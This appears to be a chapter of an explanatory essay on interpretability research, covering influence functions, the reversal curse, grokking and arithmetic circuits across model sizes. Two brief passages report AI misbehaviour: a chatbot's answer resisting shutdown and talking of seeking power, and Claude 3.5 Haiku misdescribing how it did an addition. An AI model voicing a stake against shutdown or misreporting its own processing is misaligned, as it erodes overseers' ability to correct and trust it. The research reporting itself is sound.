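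The 500 most influential passages for a factual question contained its answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions. Answers to the mathematical questions appeared in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, however, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to a step of the calculation elsewhere in the collection, in passages that had little influence.

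The passages that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation. A passage with the method for finding a slope, such as a short JavaScript function for the equation of a line, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and for all 20 with the 35-billion-parameter model. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Similar formatting explained some of this overlap, but control questions that looked alike and required no reasoning mostly did not show it.

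The collection was a small sample of the training text, so the models could have retrieved their answers from rare passages outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and they seem right, since a sum like 7 − 4 = 3 is not rare. Later work also fits their account. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract data that exercise procedures but have no subject matter.

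### Whether the method finds the right passages

All these results rely on an approximation that describes small movements around the final parameters. It will miss changes that require many parameters to move together, such as the formation of a new circuit, and may also miss what happened early in training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed 18 versions of the Pythia models through training and found that literature did more to move them toward their final parameters early on, while scientific and technical text did more later.

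Grosse and colleagues also counted only the layers that process each token separately and treated the attention heads as fixed. They searched only a fraction of the training text. They studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that turns it into a chatbot. Their scores for the shutdown query help explain why a model could produce such an answer, but not why the chatbot gave it.

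Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the first controlled test of whether influence functions find the right examples in pretraining data. They chose a grammatical construction or a fact, then trained one model with the sentences that contained it and another without them. If only the model trained with those sentences learned it, the sentences were probably responsible, and a good method should rank them at the top. The models used the two smaller GPT-2 designs and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

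The method worked on average, but individual rankings were unreliable. In the models with the most training text, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences for the construction in "there are few cars" contained that construction. The best figure was about 51% for words like "anymore" and for certain questions, and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts it was 35%. A simple search for matching words found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on the questions, but did worse on everything else.

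Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names and 19% mentioned both. Filtering out the sentences that linked the names reduced accuracy by only three to four percentage points, so the models either learned most of these facts from indirect evidence or saw sentences that the filter missed.

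Given these figures, the example of the snake in the desert is less reliable than the overall shift from shared strings to shared themes, which appears across many queries. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar shift for reflexive pronouns: larger training runs turned up more sentences with related constructions. But their largest model was smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues used, so nobody has yet confirmed by retraining that the abstract passages found at 52 billion parameters actually influenced the model's outputs.

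### Facts learned in one direction

The effect of word order did not change with model size. The most influential passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply. Deleting the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone and not from the information about who held the office.

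The same effect appeared in translation. When the team put the Mandarin translations before the English sentences in a passage, the passage's influence on an English-to-Mandarin query fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers handle words it has already read and its upper layers handle words it is about to predict, so the two orders update different parameters in training.

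An influence function might miss some slower way of learning the reverse order, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure by training models. They invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each. The 175-billion-parameter model could supply the name for 96.7% of descriptions when the training sentences put the description first, but for none when they put the name first. After name-first training, the right name was no more probable than a random one at any GPT-3 size they tested, from 350 million parameters up. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

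GPT-4 reverses a fact easily when the fact is in its prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts. The cause seems to be left-to-right prediction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, got about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama got 0%. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) showed that the failure is not due to a poor grasp of inverse relations, and that it largely disappears if the training data contain both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because many facts are rare in any amount of text. Training on reversed text as well reduced the problem. Since small and large models both predict text from left to right,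 this is one of the few cases in which a failure in a small model was good evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Later models still show the reversal curse in a milder form. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse, and that every other model tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. The reverse direction was no harder on multiple-choice questions, so the paper concludes that the models know the link both ways but have trouble recalling it. But a model that knew the link only one way could also pass the multiple-choice test by checking each option in the direction it had learned. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) adds to this doubt, reporting signs that models whose training had overcome the reversal curse stored the two directions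 as separate entries.

Of the findings in this area, this one best fits Marcus's description of a system that has seen A followed by B and so produces B after A. It does not show that the model copies, since rewording a training sentence makes little difference. But someone who knows that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can normally name the work when given the composer, or the composer when given the work. In this respect, a model's knowledge of facts is shallower than its fluent answers suggest.

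### Adding statements to the training text

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, tested the effect of meaning by changing the training text and measuring the result, without an influence function. They gave models further training on short profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. They also added general statements about countries that had no profiles, such as that nearly all of one country's teachers are women. They then asked the models for profiles of teachers from that country. If a model only continued the pattern of the training profiles, the statement would not affect its output.

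The table gives the average shift, in log-odds, toward the content of the statements for four sizes of GPT-3. A shift of 0.31 would raise a probability of 20% to about 25%, and a shift of 0.52 would raise the same 20% to about 30%.

| Test | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and prompt both name the country | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Prompt names the capital city instead | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
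| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The effect is small and grows surprisingly little when the number of parameters increases 400-fold. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters showed a shift of 1.46, almost three times that of the largest GPT-3, so something other than size mattered more.

The bottom two rows show whether the models were only matching words. When the statements no longer contained the word the model had to produce, the effect almost vanished in the smallest model, while the largest kept two-thirds of it. This agrees with the string matches that Grosse and colleagues found at 810 million parameters. The contrast is weaker in a second version of the experiment, which added statements that the profiles confirmed, and in which the smallest model kept about half of its effect.

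### The strong pastiche explanation at each size

At 810 million parameters, the lists of string matches are weak support for the strong version. A larger model, not the small one, wrote the answer about being shut down, and a passage about colonial churches could not have supplied the answer's content. The lists mainly show that the small model had learned little about the subject that a related passage could reinforce. Testing whether the small model stitches together the text it writes by itself would require tracing its own outputs.

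Between about 6 billion and 22 billion parameters, the answer depends on the task. The 7-billion-parameter Cohere model drew on worked methods for finding slopes, but English passages were only beginning to influence its Korean and Turkish answers. It would therefore be hard to name a size at which the strong version stops being true. Changes in training data affect the scores of small and large models alike, but this doesn't help locate that size, because two models can gain equally from a passage for different reasons.

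At 35 billion and 52 billion parameters, the strong version poorly describes the mathematics and role-play that researchers have traced. It fits famous quotations and partly fits facts, which the models learn best from text that states them in the same order as the question. The weak version holds at every size. Grosse and colleagues traced the chatbot's talk of seeking power and resources largely to articles about the dangers of AI. They concluded that it was imitating those articles at a high level of abstraction, which is a way of recombining known ideas.

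## How small and large models add numbers

Influence functions estimate which training passages affected an output, but not what procedure the model learned from them. Researchers have worked out much of the procedure that models learn for addition. They first studied small networks trained only on arithmetic, then looked for the same mechanisms in general language models with billions of parameters.

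### A network that memorises first and generalises later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One table covered division in modular arithmetic, where counting restarts from zero at a fixed number called the modulus, as on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

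Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all its training examples right. It barely improved on the other half of the table until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to become nearly perfect there. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Queloz and Beckmann, a researcher discovered it after leaving a network to train during a vacation.

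At 1,000 steps, the strong pastiche explanation fit the network well, because the network could do little more than reproduce stored examples. By a million steps the explanation no longer fit, although the network's size and training examples had not changed. So a network that has memorised its training data at one point in training may still generalise later.

The delay depended on how much of the table the network trained on. In a task on combining permutations, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. With plenty of examples, accuracy on training entries and unseen ones rose together. For one complicated formula, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found grokking in networks trained on images, film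 reviews and molecules, but in a weaker form and with a slightly unusual training set-up.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network represents each number as an angle. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions, 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. Adding the angles gives 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. Sums of 113 or more wrap around without an extra step, because a full turn ends where it began.

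Inside the network, an angle takes the form of its cosine and sine. To add two angles, the attention heads and neurons multiply these values according to a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar rule gives the sine. The number *w* sets how far round the circle each unit goes. It equals 2π*k*/113, where *k*, the frequency, is the number of full turns in a count from 0 to 113. The last stage of the network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

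score(*c*) = Σₖ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Each αₖ is the weight of one frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so every term in the sum peaks at the right answer.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in principle, because only the right answer scores exactly 1, but the margin would be tiny. At any frequency, the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around the circle, so the nearest wrong answers are 3.2° either side of the right one and score 0.998. At frequency 14, these are the answers 8 too high and 8 too low, but at frequency 35 those answers lie almost opposite the right one and score −0.990. An answer that is 16 off scores well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.962), but its score at frequency 52 is negative. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total, an answer 8 off scores 1.4 and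 an answer 16 off scores 2.6. The waves all peak together only at the right answer, which physicists call constructive interference.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the predictions became much worse. When they removed everything except the five, the network's error fell by 70%. Few explanations of a neural network are this complete. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same procedure, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the differences to the random starting parameters, which favour some frequencies over others.

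Nanda and colleagues also measured how far the procedure had developed at each point in training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it gradually built up the circular procedure, but its performance on new pairs hardly changed because the memorised material was still distorting the output. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes the memorised material faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Anyone who judged the network by its test scores at 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples, when most of a general procedure was already in place.

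The researchers trace the change to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the parameters. The circular procedure works with smaller parameters than memorising the examples requires, so the rule favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

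Networks of this size do not always learn this procedure. Other researchers have found one-layer transformers that add by a different method, called the "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" of Nanda and colleagues. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings alone can produce a different circuit. An argument from shared mechanisms can therefore fail even between two small networks that do the same task.

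### Heuristics in general language models

A general language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of these models do it: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find out which components mattered, they replaced a component's activity on one problem with its activity on another and measured how much the answer shifted.

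A few attention heads carried the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of those layers (1.5% of the total) were enough for correct answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several patterns apply, and each adds a little to the score of 158 until it is higher than the score of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type.

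Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons whose patterns fit a particular problem hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of other neurons. This held for the 70-billion-parameter model as well as the smaller ones.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add using heuristics, rather than by looking up stored sums or following a robust algorithm. The heuristics do not always work well together. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than the ones it got right, but they added less to the right answer's score.

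Pythia showed no sign of grokking between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of training. In the versions saved over that period, its heuristics accumulated gradually, and the ones that lasted to the end of training accounted for most of its arithmetic performance in every version. But Pythia could already do arithmetic at step 23,000, so these results don't rule out an abrupt change before then.

### Numbers on a helix

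In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They asked each model for all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that nine quantities give a good description of a model's activity for a number *a*. One is *a* itself, and the other eight are the cosine and sine of its angle on each of four circles. The angles repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that moves round a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, so they call this a helical representation. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

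Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by replacing GPT-J's activity for the first number in a sum with activity from another sum. They then measured how far the output moved toward the other sum's answer. The real activity scored 8.34, its helical approximation 7.21, a general-purpose summary with equally many dimensions 6.13, and a polynomial 3.09. The nine quantities therefore capture most of what GPT-J uses when it adds. They did worse than the general-purpose summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the representation of numbers must have further structure.

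In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two numbers to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later neurons turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the Clock procedure found in the small networks, though they could not find the step that multiplies sines and cosines to produce the new helix. Their experiments show that the inputs and the result have a circular form, but not that GPT-J uses the Clock procedure to get from one to the other.

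The helix and the bag of heuristics are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the circle with period 2, and one that responds to a last digit uses the circle with period 10. A neuron for sums in a certain range could use the line or the slowest circle. But the circles do not account for some features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and those numbers do not recur at regular intervals.

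### Two routes to 95

The same researchers used attribution graphs, the maps of features that had revealed the preeclampsia diagnosis, to trace how Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two routes working in parallel. As Queloz and Beckmann describe them, one route uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate a result of around 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5.

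Neither route is enough by itself, because the estimate of 92 is wrong and ten numbers below 100 end in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by nearly 5 in either direction without changing the answer. Almost no feature in the graph represented the complete answer until the last layers.

### One adder for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by converting the month to a number, adding in base 10, and converting the sum back to a month. Llama represents months on a circle with 12 positions, and the paper tested whether it adds them by rotating around that circle, as the small networks do. Rotation would get from 14 to 2 without an extra step, just as the small network gets from 150 to 37.

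They used questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, such as which month is six months after August. When the question stayed within one cycle, Llama got 82% right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. To locate the addition, they searched for directions in the model's activity that encoded only the month. They tested these directions by copying the activity along them from one question to another. For example, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. These swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, the success rate for months fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the neurons had begun to merge the month with the number of months to add. The same layer merged the inputs for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. At the position where the model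 gives its answer, a circle of months did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues then copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and Llama tended to answer February. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit. Activity copied from two questions with the answer March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers. So at this stage the model was representing the sum and had not yet turned it into a month.

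Much of Llama's adding depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut its accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead cut it only to 86%, mostly because of mistakes with larger numbers. The 28 include all 16 neurons that mattered for months, all 15 that mattered for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 that mattered for hours. In about 17 of the 28, one set of connections reads the month or hour, another reads the amount to add, and the neuron multiplies the two readings. The trigonometric rule in the small networks also requires multiplication.

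The neurons fall into groups that work on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In an example from Queloz and Beckmann, the question is which month is eight months after June. June is the sixth month, so the sum is 6 + 8 = 14. The largest sum in the month questions is 36 (24 months after December), and the table shows which numbers up to 36 share a position with 14 on each circle.

| Period | Position of 14 | Numbers up to 36 at that position |
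|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 14 | 14 |
| 100 | 14 | 14 |

The two slowest circles would be enough if the model could read them precisely. But on the circle with period 100, 13 and 15 are only 3.6° away from 14, so a little noise could cause a mistake. On the circle with period 2, they are on the opposite side from 14. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that work on that circle, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. Slow and fast circles make up for each other's weaknesses, much as the five frequencies do in the small network.

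Later layers turn 14 into February. Queloz and Beckmann describe this as a modulo 12 operation, which would mean subtracting 12 and naming the second month. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model does this, and it may just have learned to match 13 with January, 14 with February and so on. Llama could not do modular arithmetic when explicitly asked to, with a modulus of 7, 12 or 24. For shifts within a single cycle, most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December.

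Llama also gave wrong answers to questions such as which month is twenty months after October. When the researchers moved the activity from those questions into an ordinary sum, the model produced the correct total (30 for the October question) 63% of the time. So it had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. A test that recorded only the final answer would have counted these cases as failures to add.

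These results are strong evidence against the strong version of pastiche for this task. The model could have memorised every answer, since 12 months and 24 amounts to add give only 288 possible questions. But then it would have gone directly from "June" and "eight months" to "February", with no intermediate sum of 14 to transplant.

### What carried over from the small networks

| Property | Small networks trained on modular addition | General language models |
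|---|---|---|
| Numbers on circles | Yes | Yes |
| Several circles at once | Usually three to five | Four to six in the models studied |
| Periods of the circles | Fitted to the modulus | Fitted to decimal numbers, even for months and hours |
| Other number features | Almost none used | A line, and features for ranges and first digits |
| A single procedure explains nearly all of the output | Yes | No |
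| Sudden generalisation | Yes, with limited data | Not observed for arithmetic |

Llama uses circles, as the small networks do, and uses several for the same reason. But it does not follow their uniform procedure, and its periods do not match the task. A researcher who had studied only the small networks would have been right to look for circles in Llama but wrong about how it adds months.

Training explains these differences better than size does. A network trained only on sums modulo 113 can adapt all its circles to that modulus. Llama's training text is full of decimal numbers, whose last digits repeat every ten, and a method for adding decimal numbers is useful for many more tasks than one that works only for months. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that circular components were critical for addition in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the task. GPT-2 is far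 smaller than Llama, so circles are not limited to tiny networks or large models.

It is less clear how far the findings apply to larger models. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that their mechanism exists in any other model, and they did not test subtraction, such as four months before July. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. Most of the experiments also used numbers short enough to be read as one token. Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so it must need extra steps to combine them. The small networks show that a transformer can learn a general way to add, but their results did not predict which way a larger model would learn.

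### Whether heuristics rule out understanding

Concluding from the bag of heuristics that language models do not understand addition is an example of what Queloz and Beckmann call the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". The fallacy is to infer that no sound circuitry produced an answer, and so that the model does not understand the task, because a crude rule contributed to the answer and would be unreliable if used alone.

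With people, the inference often works. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less". A teacher who notices this has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the quantities. Haiku, though, combines its rule about last digits with an estimate that supplies the information the rule lacks. Llama also combines partial methods. One of its neurons distinguishes odd sums from even ones, which is not enough to find the answer but makes the combined result more accurate. The method taught in schools also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and a child's use of that table is not usually treated as evidence that the child cannot add.

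This reply shows convincingly that heuristics can be part of sound circuitry, but whether a particular set of them is sound depends on how accurate they are together and over what range. Pythia gets almost a quarter of sums below 100 + 100 wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B gets about one in fifty wrong. By Queloz and Beckmann's graded standard, Llama therefore understands these sums better, even if both models use heuristics. None of these experiments shows that a model has learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length, as the school method does.

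Haiku's explanation of how it got 95 was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the model used a different method. Queloz and Beckmann take the mismatch as a sign that a language model can use separate circuitry to perform a calculation and to explain it, although the two abilities usually go together in people. That would not be surprising, because a model can learn the explanation of carrying from textbooks but can learn to predict sums by any method that works. The false explanation is not evidence against Haiku's ability to add, but it means that researchers cannot find out how a larger model adds by asking it.

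## The same circuits looked for in models of different sizes

The small networks trained on modular addition differ from Llama in much more than size. The effect of size itself is easier to see in models with a similar design and the same training text. Pythia's developers built the family for such comparisons and released versions saved throughout training. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Much of the research on circuits across model sizes has followed two circuits, one that continues repeated sequences and one that works out who receives something in a sentence.

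### Two well-studied circuits

Induction heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. After the text "Anna Kowalska chaired the meeting, and afterwards everyone thanked Anna", a model can predict "Kowalska" even if the name never occurred in its training text. If each name is one token, this requires two attention heads. At the first "Kowalska", a previous-token head records that the word before it was "Anna". At the second "Anna", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and makes "Kowalska" more probable. This resembles Marcus's pastiche, but the pieces come from the prompt rather than the training text, and the procedure works even on random strings.

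The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "After John and Mary arrived at the office, John handed a letter to". Wang and colleagues traced it in the smallest GPT-2 model in 2022. Some attention heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

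To check that a circuit is enough for the task, researchers run the model on the sentence again but replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from a version that ends "Mary handed a letter to". If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit does not depend on the rest of the network for that answer.

### What makes two circuits the same

The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, and their numbering is arbitrary. Head 6 in layer 4 of one model therefore has no natural counterpart in another, even if both have the same design and training text. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which components of two models can correspond.

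| Axis | What the two models would share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components that do the same job | Yes, at various sizes |
| Position | The same layer, or the same relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Development | The point in training at which the components appear | Yes |
| Relation | The other components they work with | Yes, previous-token heads |
| Configuration | A region or shape in the space of the model's weights | Not established |

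Trott thinks function is probably the only strict requirement for two circuits to be the same, though agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that they are. He considers induction heads good candidates for generalising because copying from earlier text directly helps predict the next token, which all these models are trained to do.

He then tested development and position on a simpler component, the head that attends to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size, differing only in random seed. At 16 points in training, he gave them sentences from ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

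At all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A curve based only on the amount of training explained 95% of the variation across the 36 models. In larger models, this attention began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The layer containing the attention heads responsible was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across sizes they tended only somewhat toward the middle layers. Because these heads can form in different layers even when models differ only in their seed, finding them in different positions in a small and a large model is weak evidence that the models' mechanisms differ.

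Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to predictions. He also chose one of the easiest things for a transformer to learn, so his results may be close to the best case for generalisation.

### From 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested how circuits function in Pythia models throughout training. They used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing gendered pronouns, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they scored how much each connection affected the answer, then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

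Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text, and the attention heads they used appeared at about the same point in training. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers formed between 2 billion and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

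The heads that did each job changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to move names after 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion, but performance hardly changed because other heads took over. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm came from the expected types of head. The share was above 70% for the final step and generally above 50% for the earlier ones. These shares stayed fairly stable through training and were high at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

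The algorithm was the same across a 17-fold range of model sizes, but several details differed. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. The 160-million-parameter model did it without duplicate-token heads, which larger models use to detect the repeated name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Copy-suppression heads, which make words from earlier in the prompt less probable, made the right answer less likely in GPT-2 but helped Pythia by suppressing the repeated name.

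The measure tests for an algorithm that researchers already knew, so it would not show what else contributes in a larger model. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can learn, and they think harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

Even on easy tasks, the relation between two circuits can change with model size. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the ten most important attention heads for identifying indirect objects with the ten most important for answering questions about the colours of objects. The two lists shared five heads in the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and none in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

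### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In an early test on a much larger model, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). They focused on how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, A, B, C or D, rather than how it finds that answer.

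On a standard test with four options, the Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about chance, while the largest scored 68%. The smaller two failed even when the question named the option to pick, so neither could have served as a proxy model for studying the circuit that picks the letter. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears only in larger models because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text. If so, a small model trained on more of them might learn it.

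The methods developed on small models worked on Chinchilla. Forty-five of its roughly 5,200 attention heads and neuron layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. When the researchers copied the activity of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and copy it, much as name movers copy a name.

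Explaining these heads was harder. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the information the heads use to choose a label into three dimensions without loss, and guessed that it stood for "the Nth item in a list". If so, the labels should not matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. So the guess describes the heads well on ordinary questions but would describe them poorly on unusual ones.

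### Attention design and size

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how spread out a model's circuits are depends more on the design of its attention heads than on its size. Researchers generally expect circuits to become more spread out, and so harder to study, as models grow. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies information, called the value, from the positions that match. In GPT-2 and Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5 and most recent models, groups of heads share them to save memory, a design called grouped-query attention.

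Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, the most damaging first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
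| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5, Venkatesh's table gives one head and the text gives eight.) The difference between the families is much larger than any consistent trend with size. Part of that difference comes from the counting method, because removing one shared value in Qwen2.5 disables a group of six or seven heads. Six removals in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 can therefore affect 36 heads, more than the 22 removed from the Pythia model of similar size. The gap in factual recall is far wider, and the counting method cannot explain it.

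Factual recall also changes sharply with size within Qwen2.5. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by 97% in the 1.5-billion one and 93% in the 7-billion one. In the smallest model, the most important head was a few layers later, so anyone who had studied only that model would have looked in the wrong place in the other two. Without a model between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, it is impossible to tell whether the change is a sudden jump or a steep slope.

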